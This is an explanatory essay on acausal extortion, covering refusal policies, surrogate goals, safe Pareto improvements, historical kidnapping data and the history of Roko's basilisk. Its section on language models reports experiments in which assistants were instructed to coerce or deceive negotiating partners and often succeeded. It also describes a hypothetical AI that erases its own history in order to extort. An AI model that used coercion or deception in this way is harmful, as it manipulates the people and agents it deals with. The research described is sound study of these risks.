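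The answer Yudkowsky has in mind comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other player rejects it. Suppose the other player thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. Always accepting would encourage such demands, but always rejecting them would waste the money. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. The other player still gets $4 most of the time. If the proposer demands $9, the other player accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

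Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends this method to threats in general. In his version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash costs each driver 100. The fair outcome is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each. If the other driver commits to going straight, the target swerves 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. A target who never gave in would crash every time the other driver committed, instead of 3% of the time.

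This method is much less useful against simulated hostages. It works well for splitting $10 because the proposer loses a lot when the other player refuses. If a rejected threat costs the threatener little, the target must reject nearly all threats to make them unprofitable. Bob can pay Alice slightly less than a third of the time without making her threat profitable, because pressing the button costs her $500. If tormenting a copy costs $3, the target can pay a $1,000 demand only about 0.3% of the time. The target therefore has to leave almost every hostage to suffer if the threatener makes its threats anyway.

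Repeated demands are another problem for the policy. If Bob has a one-in-three chance of paying each time Alice asks, and she can ask five times before pressing the button, she has an 87% chance of getting her money. He has to keep his total chance of paying below one third, however often she asks. One reader of Samin's post pointed out that never reopening negotiations would also rule out good bargains when someone returns with an honest new offer.

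The method also requires the target to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about this to refuse. Another reader replied that people should obviously get out of the way of a rolling boulder, even though they know nothing about its payoffs. Samin agreed, but would refuse to move if someone had sent the boulder to influence the target. This gives threateners a reason to make their threats look as if nobody sent them. An extortionist might, for instance, put an automatic program in charge of its hostages, destroy all evidence of who wrote the program, and arrange to collect the ransom in secret.

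Samin concludes that it is never a good idea to threaten an agent who follows a logical decision theory. This may be true if the threatener already knows the target's policy. But a threatener might commit itself while expecting a different policy, and be unable to back out by the time it learns of its mistake. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between powerful AIs, raises this objection in the discussion of *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*. Readers of Samin's post also asked for a formal theory that would imply his results, and one recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem.

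### Which demands count as threats?

A policy of refusing threats but accepting trades works only if the target can tell them apart, and that depends on the default, meaning what the other party would do if nobody ever gave in. Someone who ignores a bank's warning that it will repossess her house unless she pays the mortgage has misunderstood the policy. The bank would repossess the house even then, because doing so benefits it.

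Simulated hostages make this mistake easy to exploit. If the target will pay an AI that was already tormenting people for its own reasons, but not one that started in order to be paid, every extortionist has a reason to pose as a researcher or a sadist. An AI might also rewrite its own goals so that it really enjoys the torment, then offer to stop for a fee. Samin would still count this as a threat, because the AI adopted its new goals to influence the target. But the target would need to know the AI's history to recognize the threat, and the AI may have erased that history.

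The opposite mistake harms the hostages, since refusing an AI that would have tormented them anyway deters nothing.

Threateners can also misjudge their targets, which makes the policy least reliable when hostages are cheap and numerous. The condition *e* < D/H is hard to meet when there are many hostages, because H grows with their number. If the target would give up $10,000 to spare each of 1,000 copies and the demand is $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if the threatener misjudges fewer than one refuser in 10,000. A threatener with cheap hostages also has little reason to predict carefully, since a wasted threat costs it only a few dollars per copy. The target can still point out that being known to pay would attract other threateners.

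### Bargaining as if nobody had made a threat

Another approach is to choose a bargaining rule under which no one gains by making threats. Many standard rules start from what each party would have if talks failed, then divide what they save by agreeing. If that starting point includes Alice pressing her button, she gains from having it. Failure would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, while agreement preserves the full $20,000. Sharing the $10,500 difference equally gives Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250, so Bob pays her $4,750 not to press a button she wouldn't have wanted to press anyway.

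If they start from the default instead, each already has $10,000, so they have nothing to divide and Alice gains nothing from the button. In 2022, the LessWrong writer Diffractor proposed a more general rule called the ROSE value, which aims to divide the gains from cooperation without letting anyone profit by threatening harm. Samin mentions it as one way for people to decide what is fair before applying probabilistic refusal.

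A rule like this protects only agents who use it, and they still have to agree on the default. If Alice calculates her share from the button and Bob calculates his from the default, their demands add up to more than $20,000. This puts them in the same position as the two AIs fighting over planets.

### Redirecting the threat

Surrogate goals reduce the harm when refusal fails by giving a threatener a harmless substitute for what they would otherwise attack. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann published and named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

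Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 from a humane AI and says it will otherwise torture one copy for an hour, at a cost of $3. The AI would give up $10,000 to prevent this, but it wants to discourage extortion, so it gives in only 20% of the time. Its makers now give it a surrogate goal. It must respond in the same way to a threat to spend $3 running an empty program on the same chip. If the threatener always keeps its word, the averages are as follows:

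| | Threat to torture a copy | Threat to run an empty program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI pays | 20% | 20% |
| Threatener's average profit | $197.60 | $197.60 |
| AI's average payment | $200 | $200 |
| Average harm from carrying out the threat | $8,000 | $0 |

The threatener earns the same either way, but nobody suffers if it makes the second threat. The AI can give it a reason to choose that one by lowering its own chance of giving in to the torture threat to 19%. The torture threat is then worth only $187.57 to the threatener, so it should prefer to run the empty program.

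The example assumes both threats are equally believable, which they usually wouldn't be. Making a real hostage might require a brain scan costing billions, and the target may doubt that the copy exists or can feel anything. Anybody can run an empty program and prove it. If the AI took every threat to run an empty program as seriously as a proven threat of torture, it would attract extortionists who had never had a hostage. It therefore has to work out how it would have responded to a torture threat from the same threatener, given its doubts about that threat, and respond to the harmless threat in the same way.

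An AI can combine surrogate goals with refusal. Even if it never gives in, it may still meet a threatener that misjudges it or punishes regardless. If that threatener has chosen the harmless threat, carrying it out wastes some electricity instead of causing an hour of torture.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022 as the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. The agents only need to agree to make the outcome less destructive if bargaining fails. They can keep making the same demands, and they don't have to agree on what is fair.

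Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, without knowing what the other will demand. If neither successor can back down, they fight, and each gets only 10%. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* describes how the AIs could avoid this by adding a renegotiation clause to their successors' instructions. If the demands clash and the other side has a similar clause, both successors propose alternatives to fighting and accept one if their proposals match. Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will choose clauses that leave neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. In this example, each side would get at least 40% instead of 10%.

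But if fighting does less damage, the AIs have less reason to limit their demands. An AI that expects the clause to limit its losses might demand 90% instead of 60%, just as a well-insured driver might be less careful. Its opponent could then be sure of only 10% and might prefer to have no clause. So agents have to be convinced that the clause won't increase the other side's demands. How to guarantee this is an open question.

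If an AI adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, it has a reason to avoid the harmless threats and won't provoke them carelessly. If it fixes its demands first, the other side may suspect that the AI set them high because it had nothing to lose. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, they might forbid it to change its values without their approval, and a war could then leave nobody alive to approve the change.

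Agents also need to trust that the new arrangement is in force. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments where the parties can check afterwards whether each promise was kept. They find efficient methods for some versions of the problem and show that in others, even deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

### How language models respond to threats

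Experiments on language models offer some early evidence about how AI agents might handle extortion. When Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial for such a model because it refuses both the real threat and the harmless version, so the researchers changed the prompts until the responses varied. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn its own money instead.

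In early tests, other models, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers suggest that people in the training data rarely make threats that don't matter to the target, so a model may assume there is some reason to worry. They had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats.

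They then sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario to see how often it gave in. For the training experiments, they used 69 of the 101 scenarios to train GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the other 32 to test it. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier answers than from those of GPT-4, a stronger model. The three-step procedure was less reliable with GPT-3.5. The model often refused to rewrite a harmless threat as an ordinary one, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

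In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against each other. In one experiment, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one assistant to get its preferred slot by coercion and gave it tools to penalize the other. They ran 18 pairings of models about 100 times each. The assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of the coercive runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, partly because the researchers gave them fewer turns than the others.

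Coercion therefore helped the assistant only slightly, even though it succeeded 53.5% of the time. The researchers gave the assistant one point for its preferred slot, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a bad one or no deal. It averaged about 0.54 points with coercion and about 0.5 with fair negotiation. In 7 of the 18 pairings, it did worse with coercion. The failures came mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tends to offer a compromise instead of conceding. The coercive assistant often held out for more, and neither side got a meeting.

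In other experiments, the target had to assess a request, and some threats were to harm a named person, who was then something like a hostage. When the target rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that the coercion had no bearing on its decision. But the same targets were easier to deceive. In the scheduling talks, lying got the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a deal. A model that refuses threats might therefore still give in to an extortionist who presents a demand as a fair trade.

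Models also differ in how they treat hostile opponents. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings, with disastrous results. Payne found similar tendencies in newer models during the simulated crises.

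It is less clear whether models can work out better bargaining methods themselves. CLR's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether models make or recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements.

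### Evidence from human kidnappings

Governments have tried refusing the demands of real hostage-takers for decades. The United States has a public policy of making no concessions to terrorists who kidnap its citizens, and Britain's policy is similar. Several governments in continental Europe have reportedly paid ransoms while denying it. Researchers disagree about whether refusing protects anyone.

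Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler found in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) that concessions encourage kidnapping. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and used a statistical model to look for changes in the number of kidnappings over time. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

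*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman for the think tank New America, examined the cases of more than 1,100 Westerners taken hostage since 2001. It found no sign that kidnappers avoided citizens of countries that refuse to pay. Refusal did seem to make release less likely. Among hostages of jihadist groups, about four in five from European Union countries went free, compared with one in four Americans. In 2018, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, also found no convincing evidence that the American policy deters kidnappings of Americans.

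These findings can all be true. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach and learn their nationality later. If some governments pay, kidnapping foreigners remains profitable, and kidnappers still take Americans even though the US government refuses to pay. Everyone then shares the benefit of each refusal, while the harm falls on the hostage whose government refuses. The data are also poor. Governments hide payments, and Americans may attract kidnappers for political reasons. Some groups gain publicity from killing a hostage, so they don't lose by carrying out the threat.

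A threatener who makes copies might choose its victims more carefully than a kidnapper does, because it can study a target before creating a hostage. Someone known to refuse demands therefore has a better chance of being left out than an American tourist has of avoiding kidnapping. This advantage disappears if the threatener copies people in bulk and sends demands to everyone. Refusal can also deter kidnappers by making the physical risks not worth taking, but a threatener who is out of reach and already has the file doesn't face those risks.

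## Roko's post of July 2010: the argument and the objections

Roko's basilisk, the best-known example of acausal extortion, began as a worry about charity. On 22 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted about the "altruist's burden", the difficulty of giving everything one can to a cause without neglecting the people one loves. The cause was reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a disaster. Roko knew of someone important to that work whose partner wanted them to do less of it. The next day he published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the basilisk argument.

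### The argument

The threatener in Roko's post is an AI that has turned out well. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko asked how such an AI would treat people who could have done more to bring it about. With the unstated steps filled in, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

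1. An AI that pursues CEV would want to have existed sooner, and to have been more likely to exist at all. About 150,000 people die every day, so a year's delay costs some 55 million lives.
2. Donations to reduce existential risk improve the chances of getting such an AI.
3. Some potential donors can work out how the AI would treat them, and would give more if they expected it to punish them for holding back.
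4. The AI follows a logical decision theory, so it takes account of what donors predicted about it, even though their decisions are in its past.
5. The suffering of a few donors matters less to it than the lives it could save by existing sooner.
6. It may therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risk but gave less than 100% of their disposable income.

Roko added that people who thought about this were the most likely targets, because a threat can only influence someone who has considered it. Giving more out of fear might not help them, since it would show that fear worked on them. The future could be "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those who had tried to solve it. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

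Roko mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute who had had terrible nightmares about the threat, as evidence that it could affect somebody. He described the punishment as a possibility rather than a prediction, and later that year suggested a probability of something like one in 500. One commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko replied that with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, even a small reduction in risk could make up for such a low probability.

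The 10⁵⁰ lives at stake also magnify the damage if the threat frightens donors away, so large stakes can't show that punishing donors is a good policy. That depends on whether the threat attracts more help than it repels, and the version in the post could easily repel more. It endangers someone who gives 90% of their spare income but not someone who has never heard of existential risk. The easiest way to avoid punishment is therefore never to learn about the cause, and a donor who cares about their friends would do well not to tell them about it.

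### The quantum billionaire

The trick in the post's title was supposed to let donors escape. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If a donor makes a bet that depends on such an event, some version of them wins. Roko proposed buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. The version who won might be rich enough to pay for a good AI without other donors, and the commitment was supposed to count as doing one's share in every branch. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

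The plan also involved acausal trade with hostile AIs in other branches. In *Roko's Basilisk Boogie*, a podcast episode about the post, Harry describes one aim as securing "rescue simulations". So copies appear in this part of the plan as a way of being saved.

The trick doesn't create any money. If a lottery pays out half of what it takes in, a donor who spends $1,000 on tickets provides AI research with an average of $500 across the branches, whereas a direct gift would provide $1,000 in every branch. Gambling is better only if a fortune in one branch does more than twice as much good per dollar as small gifts in all of them. Otherwise the AI would have to accept the gesture in place of the money, which seems unlikely if it demanded 100% of people's disposable income.

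### What Roko concluded

One commenter pointed out that threats of torture would make people storm the Singularity Institute with pitchforks instead of sending it money. Roko agreed, writing "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," and suggested replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people working to reduce existential risk). He objected to building an AI that would pursue CEV in this way, but not to building a good AI of some other kind, since the lottery winnings were meant to pay for AI research.

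Many retellings turn Roko's criticism of the Institute's plans into an appeal to fund or build the AI. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes a benevolent future AI that coerces people into doing the right thing, which is to build it. RationalWiki's article introduces the argument as a reason to accept certain ideas about AI or give money to develop them, though it later mentions that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. Roko did believe that the AI might torture people who failed to help, but he took this as a reason to change the AI.

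### People or copies?

The most widely quoted passage of the post describes an AI that punishes "all potential donors", and a future that is hell for many "current existential risk reducers". It doesn't mention copies, so the natural reading is that the AI punishes the donors themselves, many of whom hoped to live to see it. In RationalWiki's summary of the post, the AI simulates donors to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations to influence the originals. The quoted passage doesn't show whether Roko put it that way himself. RationalWiki also notes that he didn't argue that the target might already be a simulation, as the boxed AI does in a scenario Armstrong published earlier that year.

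Copies are central to many later versions of the argument. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the AI threatens to clone people and torture the clones. James Felton's 2025 article *Roko's basilisk*, for the science news site IFLScience, quotes Roko on punishing donors but takes the idea of a tortured simulation from a thesis by the philosopher Isabel Millar. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, the threat depends on the idea that a perfect copy of someone's mind would essentially be that person.

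Which objections work depends on the version of the threat. RationalWiki argues that the threat is meaningless to anyone who doesn't think a copy of them would be them. This objection doesn't apply to donors who are still alive when the AI arrives, since it can punish them in person. In this respect, the threat as quoted is harder to dismiss than the popular version, though it applies to fewer people.

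### Would a good AI do this?

The most obvious objection is that punishing people after the fact achieves nothing, since they have already given or kept their money. As in the case of Alice's will, an AI that follows CDT would therefore not punish them, but an updateless AI still might.

For Roko's AI, though, a policy of punishing donors would be unusually expensive, because an AI that cares about people counts the victims' pain as a loss. A hostile AI might need only $3 worth of computing to torture a copy for an hour. But suppose Roko's AI would give up $10,000 to spare someone an hour of agony. Torturing 1,000 donors for an hour would then be as bad for it as losing $10 million, and "a living hell" would presumably last much longer than an hour.

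The science fiction writer Charles Stross argued that if the AI develops from a simpler program that keeps improving itself, people alive today will have played only a very indirect part in creating it. He compared punishing them for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. Roko had already admitted that the punishment would be unjust, so Stross's point about blame doesn't answer him. The objection is more effective when applied to influence, because the less difference a donor can make, the less the AI could gain by frightening them.

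Yudkowsky mainly objected to the idea that an AI with humane values would torture anyone for this reason, and he later put the probability at about zero. CEV is supposed to capture what people would want on reflection, and few people would want an AI to raise money by threatening torture. Roko's remark that the punishment would be "utilitarian" therefore matters only if reflection would turn humanity into particularly ruthless utilitarians.

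Readers had some reason to suspect that Roko's AI might torture people. In 2007 Yudkowsky had argued that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than letting a sufficiently vast number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Another LessWrong user later suggested to him that he would also torture 100 people to prevent a paperclip maximiser from taking over the universe. But in both examples the torture prevents something worse, whereas Roko's AI could torture people only after the deaths that an earlier start would have prevented had already happened.

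People approve of some punishments as deterrents, so "about zero" may be too confident. But most legal systems refuse to punish people for breaking a rule that nobody had announced when they acted. An AI with human values would probably share that reluctance.

### Knowing the AI, and choosing it

Roko thought that people who had considered his argument would be better able to simulate the AI, so the AI would single them out. Yudkowsky objected in 2014 that nobody knows enough about such an AI to be its target. He compared the idea to the *Necronomicon*, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, saying that a reader would need to know a good deal about the monster Cthulhu before it wanted to eat their soul.

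RationalWiki objects that an AI able to copy a person accurately can see that a committed refuser would never have given in, so it has nothing to gain by punishing them. If the AI can't predict the refusal, its copy isn't accurate enough to be that person. This objection only protects people who really would refuse, and it doesn't help donors whom the AI could misjudge and punish in person.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the people making the AI could choose not to make one like this. If he expected a particular design to torture people who hadn't helped, he wrote, "I would just build a different AI instead". Roko had recommended much the same thing, though the two disagreed about whether CEV would lead to torture.

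This objection also implies that the threat is self-defeating. The AI is trying to influence the people who will decide what kind of AI to build. If they can predict that a design will punish them, they have a strong reason to reject it, so a policy of punishment makes the AI less likely to be built. The AI also needs its makers more than they need it, because it doesn't exist yet. One LessWrong reader joked in 2015 that anyone who gave in had got a bad deal, and should instead demand a vast reward for a halfhearted effort and threaten to build a paperclip maximiser if the AI refused.

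The makers have this advantage only if they understand and control what the AI will want. They might build a punishing AI by mistake, or a rival group might build one while the makers are still improving their design. But an AI built by mistake isn't the humane AI that Roko's post describes.

### What Yudkowsky rejected and what he feared

Yudkowsky's first response came within a day and was so angry that many people thought he believed the argument. He called Roko an idiot and wrote in capital letters that people should not think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering "blackmail", because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the blackmail. His comment didn't plainly state that Roko's scenario was wrong. He then deleted the post and banned the subject.

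Yet he was already treating a friendly AI as the solution to such threats. He recommended ignoring extortion, accepting mutually beneficial acausal trades, and leaving any worthwhile trades to a friendly AI. That AI could also cancel out whatever extortionists achieved, so that they had no reason to try. He was worried about threats from distant superintelligences in general. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

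In a fuller explanation in 2014, he wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV, and that he had generalised the post to a class of similar scenarios. Roko's version failed as far as he knew, but he feared that "some unknown variant" might work. He thought nobody could benefit from reading about any of these scenarios, so people shouldn't spread them, however improbable they were. He described some of the obstacles to Roko's version but held back others in case somebody found a way round the ones he had described.

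His 2010 comment supports this account fairly well, because it is about distant extortionists and never defends Roko's claim about CEV. But readers at the time could not have known that he considered the claim too obviously wrong to mention. He also withheld some of his objections, so readers had to take part of his case on trust. The obstacles he did describe, especially the advantage of bluffing over punishing, are strong enough to judge without the rest.

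### Pascal's wager

Many people have compared the argument with Pascal's wager, including the anthropologist Beth Singler in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. In both, someone is supposed to make a sacrifice now because a powerful being they can't observe may punish them later. In both, a rival being might instead punish them for obeying, as Roko acknowledged in 2020. But Pascal's stakes are infinite, so any chance that God exists is supposed to justify the sacrifice. The AI's punishment is finite and it demands all of a donor's spare money, so the donor has to consider how likely the punishment is. People can also decide not to build the AI, whereas the bettor's choice doesn't affect whether God exists. And God might punish unbelievers because they deserve it, but Roko's AI punishes people only to influence them, so it has no reason to threaten those it can't influence.

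### Could a human still be caught?

Horosphere has written the most thorough recent defence of the threat. Horosphere accepts that the AI Roko described is unlikely, and replaces it with one that has some other goal, which it can pursue only if it exists. This change avoids several of the objections. The new AI doesn't have humane values and doesn't treat its victims' pain as a reason not to torture them. People could build it without meaning to, so they may not get the chance to choose a different one. It might search the internet for evidence of people who had considered the threat and defied it. Where it found few records, it might simulate typical human minds having the same thoughts, and torture those.

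Horosphere also argues that worried people are in something like a prisoner's dilemma with each other. If they all refused, threatening them would be pointless. But some are badly frightened, and if enough of them gave in, making threats might be worthwhile for the AI. It might then punish everyone who refused, including people who would never have given in. This is the most persuasive part of the defence, because Americans taken hostage have the same problem when other governments pay ransoms.

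Unlike a kidnapper, who has to take a hostage to get a ransom, a future AI can benefit from people's fear without hurting anyone. The person at the Singularity Institute had nightmares before any such AI existed, and they were just as bad whether or not the AI that people eventually build turns out to be harmless. Horosphere takes the number of frightened people as a sign that torturing them would benefit the AI. Their fear shows only that believing in the threat can affect people, and a bluffing AI could exploit that just as well.

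Changing the AI's goal also brings back the problem of not knowing which threatener to obey. People know how to obey Roko's AI, because they know which cause to support and how much to give, but that AI is humane and has little reason to torture them. They don't know how to obey Horosphere's AI, which might torture them, because paying one laboratory to work faster might help a rival instead.

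## How Roko's basilisk was received, 2010 to 2026

Yudkowsky banned Roko's basilisk from the internet forum he founded, and the ban made the argument famous. Most people who know of it have heard that he banned it because it terrified the forum's members, but evidence that they believed the argument is hard to find.

### The deletion and the ban

In his angry comment, Yudkowsky justified the ban by citing his fear of distant extortionists and saying that the post could also give people nightmares. When he deleted the post, the discussion below it disappeared too.

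Yudkowsky also issued a notice closing the subject. Singler (2016) reproduces it in *dont read this post* and says it came four hours after Roko's post. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which would be reason enough to stop discussing it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was. He said he would remove any further comments on the topic. The notice ended with "KILLTHREAD", the command that used to end discussions on the SL4 mailing list.

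Yudkowsky banned the topic but not Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards. Roko later wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

The name "basilisk" comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had already borrowed it for his 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which vandals paint walls with an image that kills anyone who looks at it.

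### How the story spread

A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to the LessWrong article in RationalWiki, an online encyclopedia run by sceptics. The editor described an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it to keep its readers sane, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's comments. The paragraph grew into a separate article, which was the main public source on the affair for several years because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss it on their own site.

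Other sites repeated RationalWiki's account. In June 2014 someone posted part of it on the community site MetaFilter under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. According to the extract, some LessWrong users were trying to figure out how to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI couldn't rebuild and torture them, and Yudkowsky thought the basilisk wouldn't work but refused to explain why. The poster joked that reading this far might have endangered a perfect simulation of the reader.

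A month later, on 17 July, the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach correctly explained that Yudkowsky had banned the idea because he feared its spread, not because he expected the AI to exist. But Auerbach also wrote, without naming any believers, that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the assumptions that made the basilisk dangerous, and he quoted a friend who called belief in it a "referendum on autism".

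Some journalists also repeated the mistaken idea that Roko wanted people to help build the AI. Business Insider, for example, told its readers they had better help the robots. People on LessWrong complained in 2015 that none of this coverage identified anyone who had used the argument to raise money. This matters because trying to frighten people into donating is much worse than running a website where somebody once posted a bad argument.

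The ban ended in October 2015, after just over five years, when LessWrong's wiki published its own page on the basilisk. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that by then too many people outside LessWrong knew about the idea for the ban to make sense. Users had sometimes alluded to the basilisk and discussed its press coverage despite the ban.

### Did LessWrong's users believe it?

Yudkowsky alone decided to ban the argument, and most of the users who replied to Roko before the deletion rejected it. Yudkowsky deleted those replies along with the post, so for years most people knew about his alarm and few had seen the objections. The ban is the main evidence that the forum's members took the argument seriously, since an outsider could reasonably assume that a forum wouldn't forbid an argument its members thought was silly.

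Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who believed it when they were talking to people who didn't. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, by the moderator Raemon, mentions about 100 acquaintances who take acausal trade seriously but aren't worried about extortion. Both were insiders describing people they knew rather than reporting a survey, but their statements are better evidence than Slate or RationalWiki offered for the opposite claim.

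There is more support for the weaker claim that Yudkowsky and at least some users thought another version of the argument might be dangerous. In 2015 one user fairly objected that it was misleading to say only that LessWrong had rejected Roko's argument, since its founder had banned the subject instead of telling everyone that ideas of this kind can't hurt them. Worrying that someone might find a working version of the argument is different from believing the version Roko posted, but it is still unusual enough that reporters had some reason to find it strange.

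### Was the ban a good way to handle a dangerous idea?

An information hazard is true information whose spread may cause harm. Roko's argument would be one if thinking about it gave a future AI a reason to hurt people. Even if the argument is wrong, it can frighten people. Yudkowsky's notice relied on the risk of frightening people, while his angry comment mentioned both harms. A convincing rebuttal might calm a frightened reader, but public discussion could increase the danger from a future AI if it led someone to a version of the argument that worked.

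In his 2014 explanation, Yudkowsky compared posting the argument to painting Langford's deadly image on a wall. He believed that posting it had no benefit, so even a tiny risk was too much.

But people could gain something from hearing the argument. Roko had pointed out a possible flaw in Yudkowsky's own proposal for a safe AI. The AI's designers would want to know about the flaw, although Roko could have told them privately. Another LessWrong user thought that people who knew the argument would be less likely to panic if a boxed AI threatened to torture copies of them. As far as this user knew, someone playing the keeper in a role-playing experiment had let the "AI" out after hearing a similar threat.

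Two other users argued in 2015 about whether banning the topic was a sensible precaution. One compared the ban to computer security, where a good engineer protects a program even against flaws nobody has found. The same user said that German nuclear power stations train office staff to avoid paper cuts so that everyone takes safety seriously. The other replied that code becomes safer when many people examine it, so a ban leaves mistakes undiscovered. The first user answered that public discussion is more like running untested code on a system that must not fail.

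Their disagreement depends on whether people can examine an idea without exposing themselves to it. Checking an argument requires thinking about it, so there is no equivalent of testing suspicious code on a spare computer. A few willing people could still have examined Roko's argument in private and published their conclusion. Because Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish even his objections, readers could not tell whether he had a good rebuttal.

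The ban also drew attention to the argument. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Because of this effect, a ban meant to protect readers can harm more people than it protects. To take invented numbers, if one reader in 1,000 has nightmares, a post with 5,000 readers would give nightmares to five people, but a scandal that brought the idea to a million would give them to 1,000.

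Suppression can work, but nobody hears about the cases where it does. A LessWrong user gave the example of a Reddit forum where a program silently deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky might have had more success if he had privately asked Roko to take the post down. But many people had already read it, and he drew more attention to it by shouting at Roko in public and announcing that the subject was forbidden.

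Yudkowsky later accepted part of this criticism. He wrote in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that it had also been a mistake not to say clearly that he thought Roko's scenario was wrong. He said he would have written nothing if he had known how big the affair would become, but he still defended the principle behind the ban. Bostrom suggests a different approach in his paper on information hazards, where he writes that the best response is often to act as though no hazard existed.

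### Nightmares, and a worried newcomer every month

Reports of distress became more dramatic as people repeated them. Roko's post mentioned only one person with nightmares. Yudkowsky's ban notice referred to "at least some readers" but didn't describe them. By 2014, Slate was reporting that several LessWrong users had suffered nightmares and come close to breakdown, in a passage quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. Slate attributed this to Yudkowsky, but his notice doesn't mention breakdowns.

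RationalWiki says that some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas have suffered badly over the basilisk, even when they were fairly sure that the threat was silly. This is plausible, because knowing that a fear is irrational often doesn't get rid of it.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in 2023 that about once a month a new user turned up who was worried about Roko's basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. The figure counts only people who wrote about their fears on LessWrong, so it doesn't show how many others were frightened or what share of all readers were frightened.

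These users typically posted about their worries. Other people explained why the threat didn't work, and the newcomers replied with a special case that nobody had covered. Raemon came to think that no explanation would satisfy them, because each attempt to settle the question gave them something else to worry about.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* therefore focuses on breaking the loop. It asks readers whether they are thinking about extortion because the question is important, or because they were already anxious and have attached their anxiety to it. It then argues that further worrying is useless, because people should stop thinking about extortion if doing so is dangerous, and have nothing to worry about if it is harmless.

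Raemon admits that it is hard to stop thinking about something on purpose, and offers more practical advice:

- Sleep enough, eat properly and see friends. Someone who finds exercise difficult can start with a ten-minute walk.
- Find something else interesting to think about.
- Ask a friend for one or two long conversations with the aim of understanding the problem well enough to move on. Talking face to face or by video is better than exchanging messages.
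- Try a therapist or a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question and change anxious thoughts.
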